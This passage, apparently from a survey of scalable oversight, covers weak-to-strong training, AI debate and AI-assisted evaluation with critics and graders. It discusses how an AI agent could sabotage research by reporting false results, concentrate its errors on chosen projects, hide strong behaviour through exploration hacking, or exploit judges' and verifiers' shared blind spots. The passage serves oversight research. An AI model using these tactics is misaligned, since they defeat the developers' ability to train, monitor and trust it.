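The bigger limitation is that the method needs a teacher that can already do the task, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher. The amplified system could in principle be that teacher. A person cannot supply token probabilities, but Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict $H$'s decisions, and such a model could score the student's answer given the replies to the subquestions. They did not try this in their experiments, which used ordinary supervised learning.

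### Learning from weak demonstrations

In weak-to-strong generalization, developers fine-tune a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker supervisor, without good demonstrations of the task, and hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. This could work if the model already has the relevant ability and the labels mainly show it which task to perform, but it could fail if the supervisor's mistakes are regular enough for the model to learn.

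In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this on grade-school math, database queries and safe instruction following. Small models wrote the demonstrations, and larger models of up to 70 billion parameters learned from them. The larger models consistently outperformed their supervisors, but did much worse than when they were trained on correct demonstrations. *EnsemW2S* (2024) reports better results from combining several weak supervisors token by token, which should help most when the supervisors make different mistakes.

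Recursive reward modeling may gain less from this, because reward modeling was the task where strong models barely outdid their supervisors in the OpenAI experiments Leike described.

Ye and colleagues then tested two ways of training on comparisons from an unreliable judge. DPO improved the strong model little or not at all over SFT, and sometimes made it worse. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model let the model exploit the judge's errors, while a large one kept it from unlearning errors in the demonstrations it was trained on. DPO worked when the judge was always right.

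Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen. The judge compares each new answer with the old one. They replace up to 15% of the demonstrations per round and train a fresh model on the result. This beat DPO in all four settings with simulated supervision.

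Replacing demonstrations without consulting the judge made the models worse, so even a poor judge was contributing something.

How good the judge must be depends on the new answers. Suppose that the new answer is right and the old one wrong for a share $s$ of the questions, and the reverse for a share $t$. If the judge picks the right answer with probability $p$ in both cases, the data improve when

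$$s\,p > t\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{t}{s+t}$$

If new and old answers are equally good on the whole, a judge choosing between them only has to be right more than half the time to improve on the old answers. If only the new answer is right in 10% of all cases and only the old answer is right in 20%, the judge has to be right in more than two thirds of those cases.

These results favor improving demonstrations when all the supervision is weak, but they don't show that judging is unnecessary. They cover only DPO, and RLHF with a separate reward model might work better. Geng and colleagues found that DPO on weak answers was more useful than imitating them, but most of the pairs in their data were ranked correctly.

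Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. Repairing the demonstrations again worked better than DPO. The results most resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons, which suggests that people judged answers better than they wrote them on this task, even with half the time. The instructions were simple, though, such as explaining what a random forest is. In the second round, participants chose the model's answers less often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have stopped improving or become too complex for people to evaluate in under a minute.

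## Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a point small enough for a human judge to settle. The judge never has to evaluate a whole research paper or a critique of a critique. Debate therefore depends more on what happens when one system tries to defend a falsehood against the other than on how well people judge complete answers.

### The rules and the central premise

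*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both see a question and each gives an answer, which can be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. Developers train a model by having it debate a copy of itself, which is called self-play. After training, they can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

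Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Nobody has compared the beaches or the prices, because strong players go straight to the deciding point. If Alice had answered Bob by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost by conceding that Bali beats Alaska.

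Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a liar facing a strong opponent eventually has to defend something the judge can see is false, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of an image. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. This was a fairly easy test, because neither program could misreport a pixel and the judge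 was limited more by missing information than by ability.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

The theoretical case replaces the judge with $H$, a fast algorithm that checks statements without error. If $H$ has to answer questions by itself, it can handle the problems in the class P, which Irving and colleagues compare to supervised learning. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the problems are those in NP. That is the level of RLHF. Adding an opponent who looks for an objection $y$ gives $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$, the same form as judging with one helper in recursive reward modeling. A longer debate continues the alternation:

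$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate with perfect play answers every question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows as a fixed power of the question's length, even if the time needed grows exponentially.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one billion. The judge cannot count them, so Alice also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one simple test instead of a billion tests.

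Bob, however, has to know each time which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover the case where Bob knows that Alice is lying but cannot find the lie.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. Suppose that a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that contains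 no factor, and lose.

One remedy is to make Alice write out her entire argument in a form that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. For a large change to a program, though, Alice would have to document how every piece of the code works, which removes much of debate's appeal.

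Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change Bob's job so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability $\hat p$ is too low ($a = 1$) or too high ($a = -1$). If that part turns out to be true ($z = 1$) or false ($z = 0$), she receives

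$$a\,(z - \hat p)$$

and Bob loses the same amount. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages to zero. The full protocol gives Alice an opening reward if Bob's estimate for the original question favors her answer, but Bob can run the fast test himself, so her lie earns nothing there either. An honest Alice who knew that all ten claims were true would gain 0.1 every time.

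Her gain is small because Bob can deny her conclusion outright while casting only 10% doubt on each of the ten parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by raising the stakes in each round by a factor $\rho$, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its parts. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An argument in which ten steps must all hold has $\rho = 10$. An argument that a drug works because two thirds of the studies found a benefit has $\rho = 4$, since a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to remove the majority.

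With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every subquestion earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A dishonest prover earns close to nothing against a good enough estimator, no matter how obscure the argument is. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem that arose from how the first preprint defined this sensitivity.

With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed margin is only 1/4,096 in a game whose last round is worth up to 1, and training would have to detect that difference. The proof's bound on Bob's effort also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case bounds, and real debaters may need far less. But if developers set $\rho$ too low for a true but delicate argument, a prover who makes it can lose. Brown-Cohen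 and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some true claims than accept false ones.

### What RLHF's record says about this premise

In RLHF, one model produces answers and no one refutes them. Its success is therefore not direct evidence on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, even if good human judgment explains the entire gain over imitation. In the factoring example, a person with a calculator can quickly check a proposed factor but could never find it, so the human advantage in judging answers over producing them is about as large as it can be. The original form of debate still fails, because Bob cannot find the factor to show to the judge.

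Debate could also work when people are no better at judging complete answers than at writing them. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue about a large change to a program. They narrow their dispute from the whole change to one function, then to a single library call, and finally to which version of that library the company's servers run. A judge who could neither write nor review the program can look that up.

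RLHF's record is somewhat more relevant to this last step. If people choose well between whole chatbot answers, they can probably settle many small factual disputes. But they might settle such disputes well even if optimization or better data explains all of RLHF's gains, so debate's central premise would lose little support if premise (2) of the four-premise argument were false.

A learner's gap would help debate in a more practical way. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts. They expect this model to need less data and less ability than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments offer some support for this assumption, although a debate between two skilled opponents may be much harder to score than a summary.

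### When verdicts become rewards

The source of RLHF's gains matters more when we consider how debaters are trained. They are trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, so any argument that they end up honest has to cover the training as well as the rules of debate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

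1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting is one in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The evidence on optimization is most useful for the first claim. Encouragingly, it shows that reinforcement learning can turn fairly crude verdicts into large improvements. But much of the improvement seems to come from behavior the model already showed, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training tends to settle on a solution close to where it started. Such a solution may be only a local equilibrium, in which small changes of strategy don't help a player but a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues list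 this among the gaps in their argument. They cite a proof that simple games of this type can be solved quickly, but the proof doesn't cover games between large neural networks.

It may also be hard to tell when training has finished. In symmetric self-play, both sides win about half the time whether they are novices or experts, honest or dishonest. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Prover-estimator debate is better because an honest prover's average payoff should exceed a known threshold, but the payoff is informative only if the estimator has learned to play well.

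A capable model might also prevent training from finding the best strategies. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain high-scoring behavior so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hide a strong counterargument by never using it. Policy-gradient training learns only from answers the model samples, so it could not reinforce that counterargument. RLHF's record is little evidence against this possibility, because a gain over SFT shows only that training found something better, while the first claim requires that it missed nothing much better still.

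Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall significantly, that is some evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking.

The second claim depends on the judge. The theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that human verdicts on the final questions are true, so at best it shows that the agent says what those verdicts imply. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by people's biases. This agrees with the experiments on exploitable errors in automatic judges.

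Debate has one advantage over RLHF here, because an opponent can win by exposing a trick, but only if the judge would believe the opponent. If people firmly hold a false belief about a question, both agents may do best by giving the false answer, and the debate would end in agreement because neither would gain by objecting. Irving and colleagues discuss a version of this problem called belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, giving better judges more weight, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Buhl and colleagues restrict their case to technical questions partly because they expect less bias there, but they still consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument.

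The third and fourth claims limit how much damage the remaining errors can do. An agent might take 100 actions per project, 1% of them bad, and need five bad actions to sabotage a project. If bad actions occur independently, only 0.3% of projects contain five or more. But an agent that saved its bad actions for chosen projects could sabotage 20% of them with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst case for errors that the reward does not catch. They propose resetting the agent's data center between projects, and using a finished paper only if it passes every one of several debates about whether it is true. Repeated debates help much less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

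Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. It argues that alignment researchers use them mostly to justify a system after developing it, while safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

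A developer would want evidence that debate makes verdicts more accurate before training on them. Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found clear gains when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, while Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none when the judge could see everything. Part of the gain that Khan and colleagues found may have come from the debaters quoting the passage. The setting where the judge sees everything is closer to scalable oversight, where the judge often has the material but cannot evaluate it.

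In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second case with newer models. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A copy of the proposer, acting as critic, decided whether to agree or disagree and explained why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

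Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows the change in score on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

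| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
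| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing depends partly on the judge's instructions. It fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, which improved the judge's performance without a critic, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because wrong approvals did the most damage in the experiments on flawed judges.

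The critic's margin over the judge predicted where debate would help. This margin is how much better the critic classified solutions than the judge did when it saw only the solution, and it was about zero in the two pairings that gained nothing. A model's advantage at checking solutions over producing them did not predict the gains. Models in all five pairings had this advantage, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging 76–91% of solutions correctly, and it was also large in the two pairings without a gain.

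Once a critic appeared, the judges in those two pairings also tended, unlike the others, to summarize what each side had said instead of checking it. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so the study cannot show whether a large margin would be enough for a judge that doesn't check.

A further test by Elasky and colleagues supports the importance of the margin. They reused the transcripts from the first pairing but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The stronger judge scored 80.5 without a critic, compared with 69.2 for the weaker one, but both scored about 83 with a critic.

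Five pairings are a very small sample for a claim about what predicts success. A measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered more than one measure. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability could explain part of the pattern.

Judge accuracy is also a flawed measure of debate. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended within three points of the critic's own. A judge that believed the critic would have done about as well, as long as the critic was trying to be right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make this objection to earlier debate experiments in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They point out that a judge who believes whatever an AI says would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models but would provide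 no oversight.

Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an agent scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after an agent argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 after an agent argues for that, the advantage of honesty is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. On 100 grade-school math questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, honesty had a larger advantage under debate than under any alternative. One alternative imitated RLHF by having the judge score a single argument. Honesty's advantage was no larger there than when agents were rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already thought, which the researchers use to represent supervised learning. The advantage was also larger with more persuasive debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found. The experiment was small, and the dishonest models had been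 told to lie, so they may be less skillful than models that have learned to.

In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, the stronger model worked against its overseer, and oversight became less likely to succeed as that model's lead grew. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a larger lead for the critic helped the judge. The two findings are compatible if the effect of a critic's capability depends on whether its goal is to be accurate or to mislead. Training the critic on the judge's verdicts would change what it is rewarded for, but Elasky and colleagues did not train any model. They measured the accuracy of the labels, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on those labels would improve or learn to exploit the judge.

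They also tried removing the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. This made no measurable difference in the successful pairings, and the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Sudhir and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from the number of turns. They note that, in theory, longer debates should help only on harder problems than theirs. A program is wrong if it fails on a particular input, and a critic can name that input in one statement. The experiments therefore support asking for a single critique, but they haven't yet tested the kind of question for which Irving and colleagues thought a debate was necessary.

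## AI-assisted evaluation

AI-assisted evaluation usually uses only a single critique, which is as much as the debate experiments support. It is the easiest oversight proposal to try, because developers can add a critic or an automatic grader to an existing RLHF pipeline without changing the rest. However, its effect is easy to misjudge, because a model trained with this help may improve for other reasons.

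### One answer, three kinds of help

An example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows how the main forms of AI-assisted evaluation differ. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files, but only files inside a directory called /safedir. Suppose the function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, but the function would also open "/safedir-private/keys.txt", which starts with the same text but is in a different directory.

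In the first form, a model writes a critique for a human rater. The critic in the paper wrote that someone could get around the check by giving a directory a similar name. The rater can try a path like that, see that the function fails, and mark the answer down.

In the second form, a model grades the answer against a rubric. Suppose that opening the right file is worth 4 points, refusing outside files 5, and readable code 1. A grader that detects the flaw gives the answer 5 points out of 10, and one that misses it gives 10. Even a perfect grader would give it 10 if the rubric required only that the code "checks that the path starts with /safedir", so a better grader cannot correct a badly written rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rubrics written without reference answers produced models that scored 32.0 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written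 with them.

In the third form, a model is the sole judge, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. If it misses a flaw, no one else checks the answer. It can also make mistakes that no human rater would. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon.

### What the help requires

An AI critic is useful if it finds flaws the rater would miss and the rater can check what it reports. With a rubric, people do their checking in advance, by deciding what a good answer must contain. An AI that judges alone has to be right without a rater checking each verdict, though people can still audit a sample.

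The need for checking is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a rater working alone rejects 30% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones. A critic then points out a real flaw in 60% of the flawed answers that the rater would have passed, and invents a flaw in 30% of the sound ones. If the rater believes real flaws with probability $v$ and invented ones with probability $w$, the rejection rates are

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6\,v \quad \text{(flawed)}, \qquad 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3\,w \quad \text{(sound)}$$

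The difference between these two rates is $J$, the measure of how well a judge separates correct from incorrect answers.

| Rater | $v$ | $w$ | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Checks the critic's claims | 0.9 | 0.1 | 68% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Believes almost every claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 68% | 31% | 0.37 |

Both assisted raters catch the same share of flaws, so they would score the same on a test with only flawed answers. But the rater who checks gains about three times as much from the critic.

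### Early experiments with critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written critiques of summaries. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found something to criticize in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it.

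Raters might have accepted whatever the model wrote, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted raters.

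Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain the flaws it can detect. They compared how well the same model generates answers, discriminates between good and flawed ones, and critiques them, and measured the gaps in performance between these abilities. The gap between generating and discriminating corresponds to the model's ability to recognize when its own answers are poor.

The gap between discriminating (judging whether an output is flawed) and critiquing (explaining the flaw) is especially important for oversight. Suppose a function that handles files has a security hole. A model might give a 95% probability that the function is flawed, yet write a critique that mentions only missing documentation. The rater would then never learn about the security hole.

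The researchers measured these gaps on summaries, with human judgments as the standard, and on artificial tasks such as alphabetizing words. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between critiquing and discriminating shrank as models grew. A developer may therefore want to use the model's verdict directly, because it can draw on knowledge that the critique leaves out, but then no person can check the reason for the verdict.

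McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code instead of summaries, and trained their critic with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded the changes. The same contractors then compared and rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

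The models' critiques also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints than people's did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's. The edited reviews were not more complete than CriticGPT's own critiques, so the people contributed mainly by filtering out bad claims.

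Training the critic also depended on people's ability to check claims. Critics trained on the same budget without the inserted bugs did much worse by automatic measures. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against. It may be hard to train a good critic this way for a task where nobody can insert a realistic flaw.

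The researchers also tested CriticGPT beyond code, on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of those cases the problem substantially lowered its rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received similarly low ratings. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all answers, its successful flags would amount to 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found without it.

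McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that critics might introduce consistent new biases that make training worse. They also did not know how many invented problems to accept in exchange for finding more real ones. The experiments on noisy judges suggest accepting some, since approving wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. This holds only if the invented problems are fairly random. A critic that always objects to short programs, for example, would teach the policy to write long ones.

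### When people trust the helper

Later work casts doubt on how well people check an AI's claims. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

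Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. But in an exploratory analysis, they did better than the other participants on questions the model had answered wrongly.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions of the same kind, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw an answer and explanation by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

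For each question that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought at least one item on the guidance list would probably lead a nonexpert in the right direction. But the guidance did not improve participants' verdicts overall. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest that some of this gain came from a simple strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose that a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, including on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score

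$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

This strategy beats the model by nine points, although the person has not checked any of the model's claims. If the model were right 95% of the time, the strategy would add only 1.5 points. So oversight may appear to succeed partly because people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, particularly when the AI was the better one. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference.

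These results do not rule out useful critics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind current models, and neither study used a critic trained to find faults. A stronger critic would probably find more flaws and explain them better, but it would also give people more reason to trust it. The second study suggests that extra time and access to outside sources are not enough to make people check well.

### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

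A helper may also fail to find the flaws in the first place. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models checked one another's work. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model.

This comparison is between two different models, not one model before and after training, and it involved no human raters. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet directly measured whether such a decline during reinforcement learning makes exploitable errors more common. Still, Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern for nearly all of their verifiers, and in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models more often made an early mistake,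 such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

The effect depends on how often the strong model is wrong. Suppose that the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model:

| Model being checked | Wrong before checking | Wrong solutions rejected | Wrong among approved solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 68% | 25% |
| Strong, on ordinary problems | 10% | 17% | 9% |
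| Strong, on hard problems | 50% | 17% | 47% |

On ordinary problems, the strong model's approved work is more reliable than the weak model's mainly because the strong model makes fewer mistakes, and the verifier contributes almost nothing. On problems that are hard for the strong model, nearly half of the approved solutions are wrong, and these are the problems people most need help with.

When a strong model wrote the solutions, filtering them with GPT-4o improved accuracy little more than filtering them with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, models trained with one cheap judge scored nearly as well as those trained with the best judge in each test. Given the filtering result, this may be because the cheap judge is good enough or because both judges miss the same flaws.

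Verifiers also rejected correct solutions more often on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution made them reject a correct one. Gupta and Joshi report that the rate of these rejections was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A person who cannot solve the problem would have trouble telling a verifier's mistaken objection from a valid one.

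### Nine judges with two votes

Asking several models might help if they made different mistakes, but evidence cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that they often do not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine frontier judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes. The models, which came from seven families, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The study compared their answers on each of 1,000 items with the majority answer of 100 people.

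For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

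The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9% of those. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

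In some of these "errors", the models may have happened to agree on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known, it was worth 1.99. Kohli did not test open-ended grading or code review, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact number may not apply to current critics.

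Approval from three critics looks like strong evidence to a human rater, but it may be little better than approval from one. A policy trained against these critics could also learn to exploit a mistake they all make.

### Why benchmark scores are a poor test

Comparing the benchmark scores of models trained with and without a helper would be a reasonable way to evaluate the helper if the judge's accuracy were the main source of preference tuning's gains. But if optimization or data produces most of the gain, a much better evaluator may hardly change the score.

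Gupta and Joshi describe a model called xVerify that recognizes correct answers far more accurately than the rule-based program Math-Verify. Using xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, whereas random rewards had raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points. Accuracy still matters when a judge is poor. In another study from the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

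A benchmark score can also stay flat even when critics help. Suppose critics reduce the share of answers with a serious hidden flaw from 4% to 2%. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, this raises the score by at most two points, which is about the standard error of the difference between two models that score around 70%. The score would not change if the benchmark's tests missed the same flaws as the raters. The file function, for instance, would pass any test that tried only ordinary paths.

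A rising score doesn't prove that AI assistance works either. The score may rise because raters with a critic label more answers in the same time, or because the critic is a stronger model whose preferences pass on its abilities, as in the AI-feedback experiments of Sharma and colleagues. Saunders and colleagues ran into a related problem when they had models revise their own summaries. Critiques led to better revisions, but generating several revisions without a critique and picking the best may have worked even better.

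A fairer training experiment would use the same prompts, answers, number of comparisons and optimizer in every arm. Raters would see critiques in the first arm and work alone in the second, while the third would use the critic's verdicts instead of human ratings. If the third arm did as well as the first, the human raters would be adding nothing. McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques, but considered it too expensive to run.

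### What to measure instead

Planting errors in answers is a direct way to measure whether raters catch more with AI help. The test should mix flawed answers with sound ones, so that a rater who believes every criticism does not get a perfect score. The bugs people inserted for CriticGPT were more severe and harder to spot than the natural ones raters had already caught, so success on one kind may not carry over to the other. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors that are more natural.

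A planted-error test before training also can't show how well the evaluator will do after training changes the policy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong approvals and wrong rejections on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Qwen2.5-72B caught two thirds of the wrong answers among Llama's solutions but about one in six of Qwen3's, so a developer who had tested it only on Llama's would have overestimated how many of Qwen3's it would catch.

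If experts are scarce, they could first check the answers that assisted raters approved, because wrongly approving an answer is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. If they found no errors in a random sample of 200, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the approved answers are wrong. But this estimate holds only if the experts can recognize the errors.

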